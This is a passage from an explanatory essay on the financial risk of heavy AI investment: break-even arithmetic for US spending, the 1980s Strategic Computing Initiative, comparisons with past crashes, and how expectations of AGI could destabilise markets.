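The company could lose most of its value even if nobody showed that AGI is impossible. Real companies may be less vulnerable to such a loss than this one, because revenue from AI that falls short of AGI is already large and growing quickly.

Private investment in AI in the United States approached $300 billion in 2025, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*. To recover that money over five years, before most of the equipment became obsolete, investors would need $60 billion a year just to break even. If they invested the same amount every year, they would need $300 billion a year by the fifth year. That is three times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, and those companies also have to pay for staff and electricity.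 The comparison is rough, because other companies sell AI too and not all the money buys equipment, but it suggests that AI revenue has to keep growing fast to justify the spending, with or without AGI.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion pursuing general AI through its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japan would dominate the field. AI Now reports that the initiative failed even by its own standards. The loss did little harm to the wider economy, but private investors now risk hundreds of times as much every year.

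How far a collapse would spread depends largely on debt. When internet shares crashed in 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses and the recession that followed was mild. When American house prices fell a few years later, banks that had lent against the houses nearly failed, and the damage was much worse. A crash in AI would also end a building boom that has supported American growth. Governments might rescue the companies, and could easily justify doing so by citing the race with China.

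Such a crash would be instability caused by expecting AGI, and it could happen even if AGI never arrived. Fear of a crash could also give a company reason to hurry its AI development if its share price depends on AGI coming soon.
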